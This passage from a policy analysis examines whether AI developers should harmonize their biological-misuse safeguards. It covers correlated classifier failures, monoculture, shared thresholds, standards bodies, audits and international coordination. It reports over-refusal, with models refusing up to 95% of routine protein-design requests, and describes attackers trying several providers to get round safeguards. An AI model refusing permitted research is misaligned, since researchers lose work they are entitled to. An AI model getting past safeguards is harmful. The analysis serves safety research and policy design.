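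An attacker who can try every provider needs only one that answers, so the shared classifier is the better defence against that attacker if it is no more likely to be flawed than each separate one. Attackers would have more reason to study the shared classifier, because one discovery would work on five services. But its chance of a flaw would have to rise from 10% to above 41% before it became the worse choice against this attacker, and the providers could pool their money and biologists to reduce that chance.

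Using the same design for successive safeguards, such as a classifier that checks the request and another that checks the answer, can make them more likely to fail together. If each fails 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when their failures are independent, but up to 10% of the time when they share a design. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

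Combining five providers with two layers each gives four simple arrangements:

| Arrangement | Chance that someone who tries all five gets through | Chance that all five fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider builds two unrelated layers | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Each provider builds one design and uses it for both layers | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All providers share the same two unrelated layers | 1% | 1% |
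| All providers share one design and use it for both layers | 10% | 10% |

Against a persistent attacker, differences between a provider's own layers of safeguards matter more than differences between its safeguards and a competitor's. This also applies to layers outside the AI company. If developers checked their agents' designs against the same NIST list that DNA suppliers use, a dangerous sequence missing from the list could pass both checks.

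### Different companies, similar mistakes

There is a fair amount of evidence that safeguards built by different people don't fail independently, although the calculations for separate designs assume that they do.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action on a computer. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. They missed 5.2% of the actions in common, compared with about 1.1% if their errors had been independent. When Yang paired an AI judge with a fixed set of rules, the two missed only 1.3% in common, close to the rate expected from independent errors. The test didn't involve biology or attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and some of the overlap arose because certain cases were hard for any judge.

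Language models also make similar mistakes in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, so classifiers built on better models might become less independent. Writing software from scratch doesn't reliably prevent shared errors either. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and many of the programs failed in the same ways.

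The evidence from biology is thinner. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on routine research tasks and on tasks with concealed hazards. The combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues think this is because the safeguards react to the wording of a request rather than the biology behind it. That is plausible, but the same correlation could appear if some companies were stricter about everything. DNA screening tools are a clearer example, since several had the same weakness before their makers repaired it.

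Providers' safeguards already have some of the correlated weaknesses that critics fear harmonization would create. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points to shared training data, design choices and evaluation methods as causes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and Kumar, 2022) found in experiments on algorithmic fairness that sharing training data reliably made the same people lose out under several decision-makers. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how each decision-maker adapted it. If this carries over to biology, classifiers trained on the same hazardous prompts could develop the same blind spots even if the companies share no software.

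Shared measurement can spread mistakes too. If every company relied on a test that missed some dangerous ability, every model with that ability would look safe. Identical thresholds could leave a similar gap if they all focused on one kind of attacker. A shared definition of "novice" is unlikely to cause a failure by itself.

### What research on monoculture adds

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Much of their work concerns hiring and lending. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for each company using it alone. This can happen without an unexpected shock, because the companies lose the benefit of several different judgements.

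In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that one algorithm can combine those judgements. In their hiring simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged every company's estimates chose better candidates than separate algorithms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They doubt this would always be practical, since someone has to pay for the separate work that goes into it.

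AI companies could combine their biology classifiers in a similar way, and block a request if any classifier flagged it. This would catch more hazardous requests but also produce more false alarms. If five classifiers each wrongly flagged a different 2% of legitimate requests, the combination would block 10% of them. Averaging the classifiers' scores might avoid some of these false alarms, but low scores from the other classifiers could also cancel out one classifier's correct warning.

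### Settling for what the most reluctant company accepts

Suppose three developers, Aster, Birch and Cedar, negotiate a common capability threshold. Aster wants extra safeguards once a model raises the success rate in an uplift trial by 10 percentage points, Birch prefers 20, and Cedar won't accept less than 40. If all three must agree, the threshold will be 40 points. A model that raised the success rate from 20% to 32% would exceed Aster's preferred threshold but need no extra safeguards under the agreement. Aster could still add them, but its executives might question paying for more than the industry standard.

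Anterola and colleagues applied a version of this approach to a different risk, AI systems that speed up AI research. They looked for the "minimum common denominator" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already implicitly accepted. Under their proposed threshold, a model would have to make AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months. They based the threshold on OpenAI's wording instead of Anthropic's because OpenAI's requires more advanced capabilities. As a result, the common threshold takes effect later.

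Anterola and colleagues did not use this method for biology, but the companies' wording still influenced their proposed biological minimum, which targets mass-casualty attacks because the existing company thresholds do. They acknowledge that it would miss some smaller attacks that California's law covers.

The best answer to this objection is that a weak minimum can still be better than none. If Cedar previously had no threshold, a trigger of 40 points at least commits it to something. The agreement does no harm as long as Aster keeps its own trigger at 10, but a written right to be stricter doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

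Companies could also agree on a test before they agree on a threshold. If all three published results from the same uplift trial, customers and regulators could see that Cedar tolerated four times as large a gain as Aster. This would put pressure on Cedar without letting it set the limit for everyone. The objection therefore applies mainly to shared thresholds and minimum safeguards. It can also apply to shared tests if companies insist on ones that suit their own models, and to shared terms if companies define them vaguely enough for everyone to accept.

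### Rules that go out of date

A useful test can become nearly worthless within a year or two. OpenAI has acknowledged that models now score near the maximum on a set of long written questions about biological threats, so Anterola and colleagues excluded those questions as a main indicator. They also rejected expert-level performance on SecureBio's virology test as a trigger, since leading models had already reached it. A rule based on that score would still identify capable models but couldn't tell them apart.

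Making a test compulsory could also make it less useful sooner. Chan and colleagues warn that test questions can resemble a model's training data and that developers can optimize for a score without improving the underlying ability. They add that models can solve some biological sequence tests using simple statistical patterns, such as sequence length. If a regulator adopted such a test, every company's results would have the same flaw.

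Assumptions about attackers can also become outdated. Anterola and colleagues focus their proposed biological trigger on the physical and practical stages of an attack, but they treat this as a time-limited assumption. A law that permanently listed today's obstacles could keep companies monitoring the wrong stages once those obstacles change.

If every company must use one kind of safeguard, nobody may find out whether another works better. Hedden and Raghavan think this lack of exploration is perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. They simulated people repeatedly choosing whichever of two options had the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, an unlucky start could make them abandon the better option for good. Groups with separate records identified the better option more often.

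A rule that required every provider to screen requests by their wording would leave companies with less reason to develop safeguards that use AI agents to reason about the biology involved. Wintermute and colleagues expect safeguards to move towards this newer approach. In their tests, two companies' models sometimes spotted more of the concealed hazards when asked to judge a task than when asked to do it, but the improvement was small and the results were preliminary.

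Regulators can avoid much of this by specifying the result a safeguard must achieve and replacing the test for it on a published schedule. A two-year review, like the one proposed for American DNA screening rules, is probably too slow for AI tests. Frequent changes also have a drawback, because scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Evaluators could run the old and new versions on the same models during each changeover.

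Outdated tests are the biggest danger, followed by requirements to use particular safeguard designs. Thresholds that describe an outcome should last longer, though Anthropic's 2026 revision shows that their wording can also need correcting. Definitions can stay in place for years.

### The same wrong refusal everywhere

Today, a biologist whom one provider refuses can often get help from another. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design requests in May 2026 and found overall refusal rates from under 1% to about 95%. Wintermute and colleagues found rates from 7% to 74% on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. Most of those refusals came from the providers' filters before the model could reason about the task.

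Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since both sets included dual-use work. Companies that work on AI for biology carried out both studies and would probably benefit from fewer refusals. But the gap between providers is so large that uniform safeguards would either increase or reduce many researchers' access.

If five providers each wrongly refuse 10% of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent, all five will refuse only 1 legitimate request in 100,000. If they share one classifier, all five will refuse 1 in 10. Uniform safeguards keep attackers from getting around a refusal by trying another provider, but they also keep vaccine researchers from getting around a mistaken one.

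Hedden and Raghavan show why this harm is more serious for refusals than for hiring. If 90 employers each have one job and 100 people apply, 10 people remain jobless whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. The shared algorithm only changes which people get jobs. But if every applicant above a fixed score gets a job, separate algorithms give more people a chance to pass. AI refusals are closer to this second case, because answering one biologist doesn't prevent an AI from answering another.

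Wrong refusals also add up when an AI agent carries out a project with many steps. If a project has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a wrong refusal, and any refusal stops the project, the agent will fail to finish about 40% of the time. A researcher who can switch models midway might still finish the project, but not if every model refuses the same step.

The best argument for harmonization here is that a common standard can limit wrong refusals as well as dangerous answers. China's security requirements already set targets for both, though mostly for other subjects. Marshall and colleagues say many developers now choose between blocking broad areas of biology and allowing nearly everything. They argue for narrower safeguards focused on the knowledge most relevant to a catastrophe.

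Weidener and colleagues' results support the idea that safeguards can be selective. The model that best distinguished harmless requests from dual-use ones ranked only seventh in total refusals. A newer version of one model was much worse at making that distinction than its predecessor, but detected no more of the dual-use requests.

One shared system would also be easier to inspect and correct, as Hedden and Raghavan point out about discrimination in hiring. A biologist who won an appeal could regain access to every provider at once. Until then, they would have no other provider to use, so an appeal that took months would do more damage than it does now.

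Over-blocking is mainly a risk when providers use identical safeguards. A shared definition of "dual-use" doesn't require any provider to refuse requests. Shared thresholds can contribute to over-blocking if they trigger the same restrictions for a student and a verified virologist, and a shared test can contribute if it counts only the hazards that safeguards miss. Wintermute and colleagues reasonably argue that an open consumer service and a platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

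### Common tests, different safeguards and shared repairs

One proposed compromise is for companies to meet the same minimum standard on the same tests, build their own safeguards, and share fixes quickly. This addresses several of the objections, but having different safeguards is less useful if they all miss the same requests.

Testers would need to examine safeguards together as well as separately. In Yang's study, an upgrade to a rule set cut its misses by a fifth but caught none of the dangerous actions that all three AI judges on a panel had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, but by Yang's stricter count it caught two or three that had got past each panel. A minimum standard based only on each safeguard's individual accuracy would favor the upgrade, even though the crude list added more protection.

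An unusual safeguard still has to be effective. The same study's rule set missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area it wasn't designed for. One practical approach would be to require at least two layers that work in different ways, then give several companies the same secret test to see which hazards all of them miss. Evaluators would have to keep the results within a small trusted group, because the results would reveal weaknesses shared by every company tested.

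Fast repairs are most valuable when providers share a flaw. Suppose one of five providers discovers a flaw they all share, and each needs two days to fix it. If the discoverer warns the others immediately, the flaw remains open for a combined 10 provider-days. If the other four each take another 30 days to find it, the total is 130. Fast repairs of this kind work only for hosted models, not for downloaded copies.

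Sharing fixes can gradually make providers' safeguards more alike. If every provider trained its classifier on the same collection of reported attacks, the classifiers might start to miss the same attacks. Providers could limit this by sharing a description of the flaw and a few test cases, letting each provider design its own fix, and keeping some examples solely for testing. For an urgent flaw, it would usually make more sense to copy a working fix first and develop alternatives later.

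The compromise may also be too demanding for small developers. A company without biologists might build a worse classifier than one it could borrow, and that would reduce everyone's safety if users blocked by other providers could switch to its model. Such a company would probably be safer using a well-tested shared classifier and adding a different kind of safeguard of its own than building its own classifier.

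## Who could set and enforce a common minimum?

No existing body can both set a common minimum for biological safeguards and make every developer meet it. The EU's AI Office comes closest, because it can demand private results and fine companies that never signed the code, but it has no numerical limit to enforce. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that might agree on a limit sooner, but as reported so far, it would have no way to enforce that limit on companies that didn't join.

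### Four tests

An enforcer needs access to private test results, because developers have good reasons to keep many biological details secret. It needs the authority to set a numerical threshold, such as a gain of 10 percentage points in a specified uplift trial. Its penalties must cost developers more than compliance would. It also needs authority over developers that don't volunteer, since users blocked elsewhere may turn to them.

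| Candidate | Sees private results? | Sets a number? | Punishes a breach? | Reaches firms that don't volunteer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Can challenge a company's limit, but has none of its own | Fines, or a recall | Yes, if they offer models in the EU |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Probably, for its members | Could, if its members agree | Powers not announced | No |
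| Evaluators embedded in a company | Yes, while the company allows it | No | No | No |
| White House accord | An auditor hired by the company might | No, companies choose their own standards | No | No |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The auditor should | No, auditors check the company's own policies | Only through the state | Yes, if they are large developers |

### A stockbrokers' regulator as the model

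In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes an American standards body that would test the most capable models for biological threats and other dangers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train models specifically to pass them.

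Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026) that models "aren't good enough yet" to pose the new biological threats he worried about, but might be in a couple of years. He may have meant only the most advanced threats. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have treated their leading models as past the lower biological threshold since 2025, and Google DeepMind has not. The founders of a joint body would have to settle that difference early.

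The model for the proposal is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it. FINRA has power because most brokerages must belong to it by law, and it can fine or expel them. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body. That would explain why the version the Trump administration was reportedly considering in July put AI under a financial regulator, even though such a regulator has no obvious expertise in virology.

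FINRA's record is mixed. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes and found that FINRA applied its new "restricted" label for high-risk brokerages to no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. An AI body could easily set its fines too low as well. A developer that would lose $50 million in sales by delaying a model for a month has little reason to fear a $1 million fine.

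Hassabis's definition of a frontier model creates a gap that matters especially for biology. A model would qualify if it scored above a threshold on benchmarks that the body regularly updates, and models below the threshold would be exempt. If the threshold rises with the best models, an open-weight model as capable as the ones that prompted the safeguards of 2025 could soon be exempt, even though it would help a novice as much as those models. The body could avoid this by adding a biological threshold that stays fixed when it updates the general benchmarks.

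### What the three companies are planning

The federal version soon stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Later that month, The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

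A news aggregator claimed in October that the Authority had already launched, but no launch had been confirmed by early December 2026.

The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that the Authority would write practical benchmarks for safety commitments the three companies have made in public. The companies had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. They had approached two former White House technology officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it. The reported tasks do not include biology, though it was prominent in Hassabis's proposal.

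Benchmarks for existing promises could be valuable in biology, where none of the three companies has said in measurable terms how much help is too much. The Authority would fill most of that gap for its members if it chose a single trial, comparison and trigger. The risk is that it would choose a trigger that all three companies already satisfy.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an evaluator funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. They don't think an independent board would be enough, because its members can develop conflicts of interest over time. They would instead fund the writing of standards only from outside the industry, have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, and have independent institutions such as RAND run the evaluations.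 This separation makes sense for a biological trigger, because companies would save money with every extra percentage point of uplift the standard permitted.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. They propose publishing ratings, giving detailed findings only to the developer, and classifying the most sensitive details. The public could learn that a model had failed the biological minimum without learning what the model could do.

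Getting companies to join a standards body is a harder problem, because the body can't expel a company that never joined. ETV Bharat reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

### Can rivals legally agree on safety?

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies in many industries agree on technical standards, so the legal risk of a shared uplift test is probably fairly low. An agreement to hold back products is much riskier. If two hypothetical developers, Aster and Birch, publish results from the same trial, their customers know more. If they agree that neither will launch until both have working classifiers, a delay at Birch would also keep Aster's customers waiting. A court might accept the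 safety reason, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September for a narrow exemption so that leading developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who was writing them, and accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety (The Straits Times).

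This charge has some merit. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, which is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $2 billion and 19% for one that earns $10 million. If every developer had to pay for its own trial, the rule would favor large companies, whether or not that was intended.

Hassabis proposes exempting models below the frontier, letting any organization qualify by building a good enough model, and giving open-source developers seats on the board. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he also wants most board members to be independent. These measures would protect start-ups better than they would protect a company like Cohere, which might one day have to pass tests that its larger rivals helped design.

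Exempting small companies would also leave a gap, because a start-up can release a model with strong biological abilities, perhaps by retraining someone else's open-weight model, and users blocked elsewhere could then turn to it. It would be better to base the exemption on the model's biological abilities than on company size, and to have a common fund pay for the trial. A competition-law exemption could be similarly narrow, covering biological test results, weaknesses in safeguards and the trigger itself, but not prices, customers or release dates. A minimum written by government would avoid most of the legal problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of agreeing on one, although they would still lobby over its contents.

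### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers now get access to a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Amodei wants evaluators to have permanent access instead, and ETV Bharat quotes him as saying that Anthropic has voluntarily committed to "permanent, employee-level access". The reported pledge covers safety measures in general and doesn't single out biology.

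An embedded evaluator with employee-level access might learn things that a short test can't reveal, such as that staff had disagreed about whether a model had crossed the lower biological threshold, or that the company had run three uplift studies and published the most reassuring one. The evaluator could also check that the classifiers described in a report were actually running. If one organization had evaluators in several companies, it could run the same biological tests at each, which is close to the shared measurement that developers now lack.

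An evaluator who finds a problem may only be able to record it. The company being evaluated can also end the arrangement, and an evaluator who depends on its goodwill may hesitate to write a damaging report. Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting several years of funding and model access into one agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. Elon Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release (Fladgate). Competitors would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they would also see one another's unreleased products, which is the sort of contact that worries competition authorities.

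### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and leaders of some of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls. It lists biosecurity among the risks to be controlled and calls for internal monitoring, independent assessment and oversight by company boards. Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, objects that the accord leaves companies largely free to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

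The administration met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and gives these milestones:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
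- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

Meta's participation is significant because it has refused to sign the EU code and opposes a joint standards body. But the milestones include nothing specific to biology. The controls they describe are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which was the main worry after the summer's incidents with AI agents. A company could meet every deadline without changing any of its biological safeguards. Each company also hires its own auditor and has its own "minimum internal standards" rather than a minimum shared by all six.

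### Audits required by law

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits to check whether large developers follow their own safety policies. The law resembles California's, which includes CBRN weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk, so biological safeguards should fall within the audits.

Suppose Birch promised classifiers for a new model but switched them on two months late to meet a launch date. A competent auditor would find the delay in the logs. But the auditor would not object if Birch's trigger were weaker than Aster's, because each company would be following its own policy. Another weakness is that an annual audit can come many months after a release, which is too late for a model whose weights are already public.

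California's register of AI auditors addresses a different problem, which is that customers and regulators can't easily tell who is qualified to audit an AI company. The register covers AI auditors in general, not biosecurity specialists. Someone who is good at checking privacy controls may not be able to judge whether an uplift study was well designed, so biological audits would need their own standard of competence. The Standards Authority's reported plan to certify auditors could help if the audited companies don't control certification.

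The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on catastrophic risk, also provides for independent verification. The House draft it grew out of used the same harm threshold for catastrophic risk as California, and a large biological attack would meet it. The bill would limit what states can add, so it could displace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place, unless Congress lets more protective state laws stand. Like the DNA screening bills, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

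Federal verification would also need a capable agency behind it. The draft gave that role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Kahn reported in July that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months and that the centre was thought to have lost influence in disputes within the administration. ETV Bharat mentions industry concerns that CAISI lacks the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly. Amodei has asked for a much stronger federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Such an agency would pass three of the four tests almost by definition. Setting the number would still be hard, because the scientific evidence for it is missing.

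### Deciding in advance what a government will do

Panjabi argues that officials should decide beforehand how the government will respond if a model turns out to be dangerous, which a minimum for companies doesn't cover. He gives an example from 2023, when bird flu infected a man in Cambodia and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases.

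He thinks AI lacks triggers of this kind. Bill Gates has warned that AI crossed a threshold for biological attack capability in 2026, but Panjabi's complaint is that nothing followed, because nobody had decided what should. In October he proposed three triggers, all concerned with the step from a design on a screen to work in a laboratory:

| Trigger | Measure paired with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before deployment |
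| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Biological design tools mark their output so that others can trace it |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | More screening by DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers |

This approach suits biology because it relies on observable events rather than an estimate of total expected harm. It would also keep officials from treating every alarming chatbot answer as an emergency.

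The proposal needs more work, though. In 2023 the trigger would have set off a response that included billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments. Most of the measures in the table would have to be in place before anyone could notice the trigger. Nobody can trace a sequence to an AI tool unless the tool marked it first, and an evaluator would discover through independent testing that novices were solving experts' problems. Governments would still have to decide how to respond, for example by limiting a hosted model to vetted users until its developer fixed the problem.

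The triggers also need numbers, since "substantially" is as open to dispute as "significant" is in company frameworks. For the third trigger, a government could specify that AI must at least double novices' success rate in a laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling. The 2025 trial would not have met that condition. The first trigger is harder to judge because novices with AI have already beaten experts on some of the computer-based tasks in Zhang's study, and officials could disagree about whether those tasks count as experimental problems.

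### Chinese and open-weight developers

Hassabis wants his rules to apply to frontier models wherever they come from and whether or not their weights are open. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he doesn't explain how a body based in the United States would make Chinese developers submit their models. Access to American customers gives Washington some leverage, and Kahn notes that many countries already rely on American decisions about which medicines are safe. But a developer that releases its weights for free may have little American revenue to lose. Rules enforced through market access also wouldn't cover a model that a government built for its own use.

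American cloud platforms are easier to regulate. A law could forbid them to host any model that had not passed a biological assessment, wherever its developer was based. This would affect the many users who rely on a host, but not people running private copies or using foreign hosts. Testing can prevent those uses only if it happens before the weights first become available anywhere, which requires the cooperation of the developer or its government.

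China has asked for a global AI organization open to all countries instead of one led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Some of its developers also disagree that barriers to technology improve security. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access instead (TechCentral). His argument is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair a software flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even when AI speeds up the design.

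The American and Chinese governments have not signed the most recent international agreement, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Canada, France and four other governments signed it in November 2026, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta have not signed, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

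Countries other than the United States and China could act together. In a commentary summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets. They hope for a shared agenda by an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski sees another opportunity in Britain's G20 presidency, but he is writing about loss of control over AI rather than biological misuse, and he thinks the effort needs both the United States and China.

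The American and Chinese governments may find it easier to discuss a biological minimum than a general agreement on AI. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and neither gains anything if amateurs learn to make biological weapons. The convention gives them a shared principle, but it has no inspectorate to check models. A realistic first step would be for American and Chinese evaluators to run the same harmless laboratory trial on an open-weight model from each country. They could do this without access to secret weights, and they would learn whether they can agree on a measurement before trying to agree on a limit.
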